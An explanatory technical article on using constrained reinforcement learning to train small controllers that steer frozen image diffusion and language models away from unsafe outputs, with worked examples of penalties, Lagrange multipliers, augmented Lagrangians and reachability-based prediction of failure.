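# Constrained reinforcement learning for safe control of generative models

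## What is a frozen generative model, and how can a separate controller steer it?

Generative models learn from large collections of examples to produce new images, text or other data. Some of their outputs are harmful, such as sexual images of real people, close copies of copyrighted photographs, or instructions for making a weapon. Developers usually respond by training the model further or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Another approach leaves the trained model as it is and adds a much smaller component, called a controller, that adjusts each output while the model is producing it. The large model is called a frozen generator because its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training has set) no longer change. Constrained reinforcement learning trains the controller by trial and error to keep quality high while keeping some measure of harm within a stated limit.

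### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A controller needs moments at which to intervene. Image and language models provide them, because they build an output in many small steps.

*Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion models as denoising processes that learn to reverse a stepwise corruption of data. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the remaining noise, and a fixed rule called the scheduler removes part of it. The steps usually operate on a latent, a compressed numerical version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion is a family of openly available image models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps per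 image with these models, in work on stopping them from reproducing their training images. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) also used 50 steps with the older Stable Diffusion versions, in work on sexual, violent and similar content.

The user's prompt enters as an embedding, an array of numbers that a text encoder computes from the words. Most systems then strengthen its influence by classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

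guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + ω × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the guidance scale ω sets how strongly. Both groups used ω = 7.5. If the model predicts 0.2 for one element of the latent with an empty prompt and 0.3 with the actual prompt, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The difference is also useful for control. Karnik and Kim's group treat an unusually large difference as a warning that the model is about to copy a training image.

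A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one. The model then repeats the computation on the lengthened text. In each computation, every layer of the network produces hidden states, which are arrays of numbers that represent the text.

The same terms describe both processes. A state is the situation at a given step, an action is what the controller does there, and a transition is the rule that determines the next state.

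| | Image diffusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The current latent and the number of steps left | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A change to the inputs or prediction of this denoising step | A change to the computation or choice of the next token |
| Transition | The frozen network and scheduler produce the next latent | The frozen model's computation and the sampling rule extend the text by a token |

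In this description, the frozen generator is part of the controller's environment, much as the mechanics of a robot's body are in robotics. The same action in the same state can lead to different latents, because some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step. Other samplers are deterministic.

The controller can also act on a summary of the state. Han and Lee's controller for Stable Diffusion v1.5 receives 34 numbers: summary statistics of the latent and of the predicted noise, a score for how unsafe the emerging image looks, and the time step. Because these numbers omit much of the state, the controller includes a recurrent network that carries a memory of earlier observations and interventions from step to step.

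### Rewards, critics and the constraint

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores what happens. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 49 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full value. A value function gives the expected total from a given state onwards if the controller follows a particular policy.

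In many of these problems the reward comes late. Karnik and colleagues give a reward only at the last step, based on how well the finished image matches the prompt. They measure the match by CLIP similarity, using CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a common space. When the score is good, it is hard to tell which of the 50 interventions were responsible.

Actor-critic training addresses this with two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function, which gives a forecast of reward at every step. In each round, the controller intervenes in a batch of generations. Training then moves the critic's forecasts towards the rewards that followed, and shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly or that did better than it forecast. Only these two small networks change. Two standard actor-critic algorithms recur in the literature. Han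 and Lee use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Karnik's group use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

So far there is only a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost, a second number that measures harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it in the standard way. Write π for the policy, r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps and c₀, c₁, c₂ for the costs. Then

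J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] is the expected reward,

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] is the expected cost,

and the problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit d is called the budget, and there can be several costs, each with its own budget. Training commonly enforces a budget through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises when the policy exceeds the budget.

The E makes this a limit on an average. Suppose that an unsafe image has a cost of 1, a safe image has a cost of 0, and d is 0.01 (ignoring the discount). A controller then meets the constraint if at most 1% of images across all requests are unsafe, even if it fails every time on a prompt that makes up 0.5% of those requests. Stricter versions apply the limit to a different quantity. Karnik's group, for instance, constrain an estimate of the worst moment still to come, which is meant to keep generation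 out of the backward reachable tube. This tube is the set of states from which generation will run into failure if the controller keeps following a given policy, though a different policy might still avoid it.

Han and Lee's learned controller steers a frozen generator, but their system is not a CMDP because it subtracts harm from the reward and sets no budget for harm.

CMDPs are much older than the generators. They come from operations research, where Eitan Altman's 1999 book became the standard reference. Linear programming finds the best policy for small problems with known transition rules, but it does not work for a neural network controlling a robot. For such cases, Achiam and colleagues developed an algorithm that restricts each update so that the expected cost can exceed its limit only by a bounded amount. They tested it on simulated robots learning to move. Safe RLHF, published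 in 2023 by researchers at Peking University, applied a constraint to language models by modifying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of fine-tuning a model towards answers that people prefer. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then fine-tuned the language model's own weights to raise reward while keeping cost within a limit.

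### Where a controller can act

With the generator frozen, the constraint has to work through some point of access to the generating process. There are at least six:

- The prompt embedding. Karnik and Kim's controller shifts a compressed, 64-number version of the embedding at every denoising step, so the network receives a slightly different prompt from the one the user typed.
- The predicted noise. Han and Lee compute the direction in which an unsafe concept would push the image, keep the part that the user's prompt shares, and subtract it from the guided prediction. Their controller outputs one number between 0 and 1, which sets how much to subtract.
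- The initial noise. A diffusion model's output depends on the noise it starts from, and a controller can choose that noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues did this in 2025 with DSRL, a method for steering diffusion models that control robots.
- The hidden state. Plug and Play Language Models, a method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, nudges a language model's internal activations towards a chosen topic or tone. It uses gradients from a small classifier and no reinforcement learning.
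- The choice of token. A controller can pass over a candidate continuation when a harmful answer is likely to follow. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat response generation as a CMDP and steer it without modifying the model's weights.
- An agent's proposed action. When a language model drives a simulated car or runs an online shop, a controller can replace a risky action before it takes effect, as Pandya and Bland (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, do in both settings.

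The choice among these affects how much quality is lost for a given gain in safety. Karnik and colleagues tested ten prompts that reliably made Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce a training image. During the first ten denoising steps, they added random noise to either the prompt embedding or the image latent, then measured similarity to the training image with a copy-detection score, which was 0.90 without noise. One level of noise in the embedding cut the score to 0.31 and lowered CLIP similarity to the prompt from 0.34 to 0.29. Noise in the latent that reduced copying by about the same amount (to 0.30) lowered CLIP similarity to 0.24. This is some reason to prefer the embedding for this problem. But random noise is a poor substitute for a trained controller, and ten prompts is a small sample, so the test does not rule out good control through the latent.

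### How steering differs from retraining and from blocking

Retraining changes the weights so that the model is less likely to produce harmful outputs. Blocking leaves the weights unchanged and uses a filter to reject the prompt or a classifier to inspect the finished output and withhold it. Steering acts during generation, and the user still receives an output.

Han and Lee object to blocking because each filter guards one stage, so an attacker can move to another, for example by rewording a prompt until the text filter misses it. Blocking can also fail when a model acts in the world because, as Pandya and Bland stress, refusing to act is not always safe. If a driving system detects danger and then stops issuing commands, the car can still crash.

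The case against retraining is less clear-cut, because retraining can damage a model but doesn't always. Ji and colleagues describe methods such as RLHF as expensive and prone to overfitting. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) says that previous fine-tuning methods for safe image generation that relied on data generated in advance caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. But its own method also retrains the model, using images that the model produces during training, and the paper reports that the model's score rose from 42.08% to 47.83% on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the objects and arrangements described in the prompt.

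Because the original model is frozen, whoever runs it can switch the controller off and recover exactly the old behaviour, or keep several controllers for different rules. Changing the rules means training a new controller, which for Han and Lee is a network of about 0.8 million parameters. However, Han and Lee trained a separate controller for each of three Stable Diffusion versions. Karnik's group also need a new controller and a newly calibrated danger threshold for each model, but the component that compresses prompt embeddings can serve several models that share a text encoder.

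Frozen weights also don't ensure that outputs stay as good while the controller is running. Karnik and colleagues found little change on 1,000 ordinary captions, where CLIP similarity fell from 0.3118 to 0.3077. But their design compresses and restores the embedding, which alters it slightly even when the controller makes no shift. This alone lowered the copy-detection score on memorised prompts from 0.64 to 0.57. In Han and Lee's design, a controller output of zero leaves the original prediction unchanged, which seems preferable if most requests are harmless.

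Training the controller for Stable Diffusion v1.4 took Karnik's group about 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The controller raised the time per image from 2.30 to 2.93 seconds, an increase of about 27%. Generation time also depends on how often a controller intervenes. Han and Lee's system took 2.05 seconds per image when it intervened at every fifth step and 4.35 seconds when it intervened at every step.

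Both image controllers read and alter quantities inside the generating process, so a customer who receives only finished images from a hosted service cannot install one. A controller that works on an agent's proposed actions needs less access, and Pandya and Bland present theirs as something developers can wrap around any model. With either kind of controller, the harmful capability is still in the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can require the controller, but anyone who downloads public weights can leave it out.

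## How does a constraint differ from a penalty in the reward?

A penalty and a constraint both steer a controller away from harm. A penalty, such as the one in Han and Lee's image controller, sets how much quality the controller will give up for a given reduction in harm, so the amount of harm that results depends on the problem. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead limits harm directly with a budget, and the trade-off between quality and harm at that limit depends on the problem.

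Safety papers often call the penalty "reward shaping", which is confusing because older papers use the term for a technique that cannot impose a limit.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In the older sense, shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way, to speed up learning when the real reward comes late. Badly chosen extras can mislead it. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for steps away, it can collect bonuses for ever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. Their remedy starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

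F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. A step that raises the potential earns a bonus, and the step back loses it again. Over a whole run the discounted extras cancel, apart from a term for the first state and a term for the last. If the potential of every final state is zero, the extras always add up to −Φ(first state), whatever the controller does in between. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

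Suppose a designer sets Φ to minus a danger score to steer an image controller away from unsafe images. With γ = 1, a run whose danger score goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.7 and then ends, where the potential is zero, receives extra rewards of −0.4, −0.3 and +0.7. The final +0.7 cancels the earlier penalties for approaching danger. The designer could prevent this by leaving the potential of an unsafe final image at −0.7, but that would be a real penalty on the outcome, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

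*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the problem. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with different Q-values, which are its estimates of the total reward that follows each action. Potential-based shaping may therefore help a controller learn sooner by giving it better initial estimates, but if the best policy exceeded the budget before shaping, it still does afterwards.

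### A fixed weight on harm

Safety papers usually use "reward shaping" to mean the penalised reward r − λc, where r is the reward, c the cost and λ a weight that someone chooses by hand. This fixed penalty is meant to change which policy is best. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field often uses the name "reward shaping method" even when λ changes during training. The name therefore doesn't show whether a system has a limit on cost, so it is better to check whether the designers state one and whether anything adjusts λ to meet it.

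A small example shows the effect of a fixed penalty weight. A controller can leave a frozen image generator alone, intervene mildly or intervene strongly. Each choice has an average image quality and a probability of producing an unsafe image, and the budget allows unsafe images in at most 10% of cases.

| Intervention | Quality | Unsafe probability | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.6λ |
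| Mild | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2λ |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When λ is below 0.25, not intervening scores highest. Mild intervention scores highest between 0.25 and 2, and strong intervention does above 2. As λ increases, the unsafe rate therefore jumps from 60% to 20% and then to 0%. No value of λ makes the controller settle at 10%, even if the designer raises it in small steps.

The constrained optimum is to intervene mildly half of the time and strongly the other half. This gives an unsafe rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and a quality of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Used alone, only the strong intervention meets the budget, and its quality is 0.5. Mixing no intervention with strong intervention also meets the budget, but its quality is only about 0.58.

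The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose λ is 1.5, so the controller chooses the mild intervention, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for the strong one. A new quality model then scores everything half as high, so the three qualities become 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25. The mild intervention now scores 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 and the strong one 0.25, so the controller switches to strong even though the images haven't changed. The constrained optimum is still the even mix, because the budget limits only the unsafe rate.

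### From a budget to a multiplier

To solve a constrained problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, one can turn the budget into a weight. The Lagrangian does this. With J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected cost and d for the budget, it is

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(d − J_C(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracketed term is the unused part of the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget, this term is negative, and increasing λ lowers L without limit. If the policy stays within the budget, the lowest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. We can therefore solve the constrained problem by minimizing L over λ for each policy, then choosing the policy with the highest minimum.

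The useful step is to reverse the order, fixing λ and looking for the best policy. Rearranged, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[(r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + …] + λd.

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for any given λ, the best policy is the one that ordinary reinforcement learning finds for the reward r − λc. The value of L that this policy reaches, g(λ), is called the dual function. g(λ) is never lower than the constrained optimum, because L is at least J(π) for any policy π within the budget. The aim is then to find the λ that minimizes g.

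In the example, g(λ) is the highest of the three penalised scores plus 0.1λ. It is 1.0 at λ = 0, 0.875 at λ = 0.25, 0.7 at λ = 2 and 0.8 at λ = 3. Its minimum, 0.7 at λ* = 2, equals the quality of the even mix. This equality is called strong duality.

To reach λ*, training moves downhill on g. The slope of g at λ is d − J_C(π), where π is the best policy for that λ, so a downhill step of size η is

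λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

This is the dual update. The final value of λ is how much quality would increase per unit increase in the permitted unsafe rate. At λ* = 2, raising that rate by 0.01 would increase quality by 0.02.

When strong duality holds, the best value under a fixed penalty with weight λ*, plus λ*d, equals the best value of the constrained problem. The result for finite problems, which Kushwaha's group take from Altman's 1999 work, allows randomized policies. One sufficient condition for strong duality is that some policy keeps its expected cost below the budget, as strong intervention does here. The result holds because a policy can be described by how often it uses each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the CMDP becomes a linear program.

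Even then, the right weight may not identify the right policy. At λ = 2, mild intervention, strong intervention and every mixture of the two have the same penalised score of 0.5. These policies include the constrained optimum, but also mild intervention alone, which has twice the permitted unsafe rate. If the budget were 0.2, mild intervention alone would be optimal, and any weight between 0.25 and 2 would select it. Strong duality can also fail when a neural network can't represent the necessary mixtures. A controller that always makes the same choice in the same state can reach a quality of only 0.5 within the budget of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the best mixture.

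In practice, a constraint with a learned multiplier is a penalty whose weight adapts during training. At each training step, the controller learns from r − λc with the current λ. The finished network does not enforce the budget once training stops. Trying twenty fixed weights and keeping one that meets the budget is much the same search done by hand, so a fair experiment compares a learned multiplier with a well-tuned fixed weight. If the reward scale, the prompts or the generator change, retraining the controller also readjusts a learned multiplier, whereas someone has to notice that a hand-chosen weight is wrong and retune it.

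### Running the update

Suppose training starts from λ = 0 with a step size of 1, and in each round the controller picks the intervention with the highest penalised score, choosing the mild one in a tie.

| Round | λ | Intervention | Unsafe probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Mild | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 to 16 | 0.6 to 1.9 | Mild | 0.2 | +0.1 each |
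| 17 | 2.0 | Mild | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 18 | 2.1 | Strong | 0 | −0.1 |
| 19 | 2.0 | Mild | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 2.1 | Strong | 0 | −0.1 |

From then on, λ alternates between 2.0 and 2.1, and the controller alternates between mild and strong. Over any two consecutive rounds, the unsafe rate averages 0.1 and the quality averages 0.7, which is exactly the constrained optimum. But the last policy is never optimal. If training stops after round 19, the controller produces unsafe images 20% of the time. If it stops after round 20, the controller is safe but gives up more quality than it needs to.

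One remedy is to save policies from several rounds and choose one at random for each request. Another is to train a single policy that randomizes its actions. A controller that can vary its strength continuously may not need to mix, if some intermediate strength does at least as well as the mixture.

The controller also exceeded the budget in each of the first 17 rounds, with an average unsafe rate of about 22%. This matters little if the unsafe images exist only on a training server, but a great deal if an agent learns while it acts in the world. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues bounds the overshoot by solving a small constrained problem at each update. The bound, which Kushwaha and colleagues derive step by step, is √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)². Here δ limits how far the policy can move, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action.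 With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.001, the permitted excess is 1.4, which places no restriction on a cost that is a probability. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the bound guarantees little for long runs.

### Why multipliers misbehave

The alternation in the example is mild because the controller adapts fully in each round and the cost figures are exact. In real training, both the policy and the cost estimates lag. Suppose each cost figure reaches the update five rounds late. When λ passes 2, the figures from the last five rounds of mild intervention have not yet arrived, so λ keeps rising after the controller has switched to strong intervention. λ ends up swinging between 1.5 and 2.6, and the controller alternates between eleven rounds of mild intervention and eleven of strong.

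Changing the step size replaces one problem with another. With a step of 0.1 and no delay, λ takes 180 rounds to reach 2, and the controller exceeds the budget in all of them. With a step of 10, λ jumps to 5 after one round, and the controller intervenes strongly until λ comes back down.

The cause is that λ is a running total. With a step of 1, it equals the total amount by which policies so far have exceeded the limit minus the total amount by which they have stayed under it (as long as λ stays above zero), so it reflects past policies more than the current one. Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise controls, and PID Lagrangian methods borrow their solution by adding one term for the current excess and another for how fast the excess is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026)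 objects that these methods bring extra settings to tune, have no theoretical guarantee and, according to an earlier empirical study, often do no better than the plain update.

Wrong cost estimates can do more damage than oscillation because they may go unnoticed. Suppose the cost network estimates that mild intervention produces an unsafe image with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.2. After the first round, λ is 0.5 and the controller intervenes mildly. The estimated cost then equals the budget, so λ stops changing. The training curves look perfect, but the controller produces twice as many unsafe images as the budget allows.

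Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, describe how such errors can compound. Early in training, poor cost estimates move the policy in bad directions, and λ then responds to cost estimates for that bad policy. They find the problem worse when an algorithm learns from stored data produced by earlier policies. Their method averages the estimates of several cost networks with different starting weights, while Zhang and colleagues train two networks and use the higher estimate. Averaging reduces random error and taking the higher estimate favours caution, but neither corrects an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by a harm detector that misses a whole category of images.

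Budgets can also be impossible to meet. If the strong intervention still gave unsafe images 15% of the time, no policy could reach 10%. λ would then rise by at least 0.05 every round, and quality would matter less and less until the controller chose the strong intervention regardless of its effect on the image. The theory doesn't cover this case, because Kushwaha's group and Cheng's group both assume that some policy meets the budget. The multiplier's continued rise would at least be a visible warning, which a fixed penalty would not give.

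The last difficulty is that every state shares one multiplier. Suppose the risky prompts in the example make up 10% of requests. The other 90% are routine, with an unsafe probability of 0.1 without intervention and 0 with a mild one, at the same qualities as before. If the limit of 0.1 applies to the average over all requests, the best single multiplier is 1. The controller then intervenes mildly on every risky prompt, which still leaves 20% of those images unsafe. It also intervenes on one in nine routine prompts, although they all meet the 10% limit without intervention. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in robots, where policies with one shared multiplier are too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe near hazards. To hold each kind of prompt to 10%, the controller needs a multiplier of 2 for risky prompts and 0 for routine ones.

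### Augmented Lagrangians and a multiplier for each state

The augmented Lagrangian, which goes back to work on optimisation in 1969, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. In effect, it replaces the weight λ by

λ + ρ × (expected cost − budget),

or by zero if this is negative. The number ρ sets how sharply the weight responds. The total λ still builds up over time, but the added part reflects the current policy, so the penalty no longer has to wait for λ to catch up.

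In the example with three interventions, suppose that ρ = 10, λ starts at 0, and the penalty applies to the average cost of whatever mixture the controller adopts. Mild intervention exceeds the budget by 0.1, so the weight there is 10 × 0.1 = 1. This lies between 0.25 and 2, so the controller intervenes mildly, and the update raises λ to 1. In the next round the weight at mild intervention is 1 + 1 = 2, the controller still intervenes mildly, and λ becomes 2. Now the weight is exactly 2 when the unsafe rate is 10%. Using mild intervention slightly more often raises the weight above 2, and using it slightly less often lowers the weight below 2, so the even mix is the only best policy and λ stays at 2. The plain update with a step of 10 would have raised λ to 5 and ended up alternating between 2 and 3. Real training doesn't find the best mixture in every round, but the example shows why the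 squared term can stop the switching.

Zhang and colleagues combine this with a separate multiplier for each state. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network computes the multiplier λ from the state. An earlier method, feasible actor-critic, did the same, and its training oscillated noticeably. Zhang's group give two reasons why using a network makes the oscillation worse. First, when training raises the multiplier at a hazard, the network also raises it for safe states nearby. Second, once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, it stops producing training data there, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still necessary.

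Their method, ALaM, therefore changes how the network learns. The usual approach adjusts the network's weights in the direction that raises λ where there is a violation, but because each weight affects many states, the resulting change in λ isn't the intended one. ALaM first computes the value that λ should have at each state,

target = max(0, λ(state) + ρ × excess expected cost from that state),

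and then trains the network to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary prediction problems. The multiplier network updates only once for every 200 policy updates, which gives the policy time to adapt. ρ grows by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

The researchers tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems such as reaching a target without touching obstacles or running without breaking a speed limit. Each method trained for 4 million steps with five random seeds. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost over the last tenth of training, and its results varied less than those of the seven other methods. On the tasks where a robot must press buttons among hazards, some of the other methods went far over the cost limit, including Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with one multiplier. Others, including the PID version and the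 earlier multiplier network, were safer but had lower returns. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but trained the multiplier network in the usual way, oscillation increased and both return and safety got worse, which is fairly direct evidence that the regression step matters.

Maps of the learned multipliers also make physical sense. As a robot moves faster, the multiplier rises around an obstacle because the robot needs more room to brake. It falls inside the obstacle because the robot will leave it sooner.

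Zhang's group rescaled each task's scores between the worst and the best method before averaging, so the summary ranks the methods but doesn't show how many violations remained. In the experiments, they also allowed up to 0.1 expected discounted violations instead of none, because the strict requirement made policies too cautious. Their proof that the multipliers converge relies on assumptions that neural network controllers generally don't satisfy: that the network can represent any function, that each round finds the best policy, and that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy.

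Cheng and colleagues study a diffusion model that is itself the controller. It produces a robot's next action by removing noise step by step, and training changes its weights, so it is not a frozen generator. They aim for a policy in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(penalised score / β),

where the temperature β sets how much randomness remains. The penalised score then acts like a landscape, and each denoising step moves the action uphill. This makes the policy sensitive to λ. In the three-intervention example with β = 0.01, the controller intervenes mildly half of the time at λ = 2, but only 12% of the time at λ = 2.1. With β = 0.1 the share falls only to 45%. Errors in the estimated reward and cost add spurious peaks to the landscape, and the denoising steps can end on them.

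The ALGD method uses the augmented Lagrangian to smooth the landscape near the cost limit. With the ordinary Lagrangian, λ fluctuated strongly during training and the policy kept returning to risky, high-reward actions. With the augmented Lagrangian, λ eventually settled at zero and the policy came within the limit much sooner. ALGD met the cost limit on every task tested from Safety-Gym and MuJoCo, two families of robot simulations. A method that kept the robot inside an estimated safe region was also safe but earned less reward.

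They also claim that the squared term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their proof assumes that whenever λ* is above zero, every action of the optimal policy has a cost exactly at the limit. The problem they set out to solve limits only the average cost. In the three-intervention example, the optimal policy mixes one action above the limit with one below it. With a budget of 0.05, it uses mild intervention for a quarter of requests. But at λ* = 2 and ρ = 10, a squared penalty on each action separately gives mild intervention a score of 0.49 and strong intervention 0.59, so the controller would always intervene strongly. The squared term can therefore change the solution as well as steady the training, though this doesn't undermine the experiments, since λ can move to another value.

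The two groups agree that adding an augmented Lagrangian with one multiplier to SAC isn't enough. In Zhang's tests this reduced the oscillation somewhat but often lowered the return, and Cheng's group saw no consistent improvement. Cheng and colleagues blame SAC's policy, which draws actions from a single bell curve and so can't represent several separate good options. But Zhang and colleagues blame the multiplier, and they got good results while keeping SAC. Their results are some evidence against the bell-curve explanation, though neither group tested the other's method. Both worked only in simulation, where the simulator detects with certainty when a robot touches an obstacle. A controller for an image or language model usually has to rely on a learned detector for its cost, and a steadier multiplier doesn't correct the detector's errors.

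### What the limit applies to

So far the limit has mostly applied to an average. A limit of 0.1 allows quite different behaviour when it applies to something else. The table gives the best policy for each type of limit, using the mixture of 90% routine and 10% risky prompts, with a cost of 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe one.

| What must be at most 0.1 | Routine prompts | Risky prompts | Unsafe images, risky prompts | Average quality |
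|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost over all requests | None for 8 in 9, mild for 1 in 9 | Mild | 20% | 0.98 |
| Expected cost for each kind of prompt | None | Half mild, half strong | 10% | 0.97 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes | Mild | Half mild, half strong | 10% | 0.88 |
| Cost of every image, with probability one | Mild | Strong | 0% | 0.86 |

Replacing the limit on the overall average with a limit for each kind of prompt lowers quality very little here and halves the unsafe rate where the danger is concentrated. Eliminating the risk entirely lowers quality much more, mostly because every routine prompt then needs an intervention to remove a one-in-ten risk.

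The worst-tenth limit is a version of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is useful when outcomes differ in severity, because an average can hide a few disasters. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits often don't fit the linear structure of CMDPs and need special algorithms.

If a failure can happen at most once and has a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a failure at the last of 50 steps counts for only 0.61, so a limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost permits a 1.6% rate of failures at that step. Harm in image generation often becomes measurable only at the end, so it is easy to set a looser limit than intended.

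A limit on each step differs from a limit on a whole run. Three steps with costs of 0.05 each stay below a per-step limit of 0.1 but add up to 0.15. An almost-sure limit of 0.1 on the total rules out such a run with probability one. A controller can enforce this limit more easily if its state includes the remaining budget, as in Ji and colleagues' work on language models.

When the limit is zero, most of these distinctions disappear, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The difference between a constraint and a fixed penalty also disappears. In the example, any weight above 2 makes the controller intervene strongly on risky prompts and mildly on routine ones, just as a limit of zero does. But the dual update works badly with a limit of zero. Costs can never be below the limit, so λ can never fall, and every false alarm from a detector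 raises it permanently. According to Kushwaha's group, many systems therefore enforce hard limits with a separate mechanism that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. This mechanism needs a model or learned predictor to identify dangerous actions before they take effect.

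## How can a controller tell that an output will be unsafe before it is finished?

A classifier can recognise an insult after it is written, but a controller must predict the insult several words earlier to prevent it, when the text may still look harmless. Control engineers make such predictions for cars and aircraft with reachability analysis, which finds the situations from which a system will end up in danger. Researchers have adapted this method to frozen generators by training a small network to make the prediction from the generator's hidden states.

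### The lowest margin

Reachability analysis starts from a failure set, the set of all unsafe states. For a robot, these might be all positions in which it touches a wall, and for a language model, all texts that a classifier rates as probably offensive. A margin function ℓ gives each state a score that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For text, a simple choice is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text is offensive. A text with a probability of 10% then has a margin of 0.4, and one with a probability of 70% has −0.2.

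Suppose an answer takes four steps, and the margins of the growing text are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The text enters the failure set at the third step and leaves it at the fourth, perhaps because an apology follows an insult. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up scores over time, and these add up to 0.6, which looks safe because the safe steps offset the unsafe one. A long enough polite passage could offset any insult in this way. The lowest margin, −0.2, correctly identifies the answer as unsafe, because the minimum is zero or negative exactly when the text has been in the failure set at some point. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for robots. The objective of a safety problem is a minimum or maximum over time, whereas the usual objective in reinforcement learning is a sum.

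A sum over steps can identify unsafe runs if safe steps add zero, as with a CMDP cost of 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. But every safe run then gets the same total of zero. The lowest safety margin in a run also shows how close a safe run came to failure, so training can increase that margin before any failure happens.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

A car that needs 30 metres to stop has not yet crashed when it is 10 metres from a wall, but on a narrow road the driver can no longer prevent the crash. This state is outside the failure set but inside the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set at some time up to a given horizon, whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, distinguishes this tube from the backward reachable set, which covers only failures at the final moment.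 In the four-step answer, the failure comes in the middle and the final margin is positive, so only the tube can include its starting point.

In principle, a controller can test a state by trying every allowed way of intervening and finding the lowest safety margin on each resulting run. The highest of these lowest margins is the value of the state. If it is negative, no allowed intervention can keep the run safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains this for robots whose controllers plan in a learned model of the world.

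This value is hard to compute, and many systems estimate an easier one that assumes a particular controller or none. For example, the lowest future margin for a half-written answer might be −0.2 if the frozen model continues alone, −0.05 if an imperfect controller keeps acting as it does now, and 0.1 with the best allowed interventions.

| Set of states | Failure follows if | Value in the example | Is the half-written answer in the set? |
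|---|---|---|---|
| True backward reachable tube | the controller does the best it is allowed to do | 0.1 | No |
| Set for the current controller | the current controller carries on unchanged | −0.05 | Yes |
| Set with no intervention | the frozen model continues alone | −0.2 | Yes |

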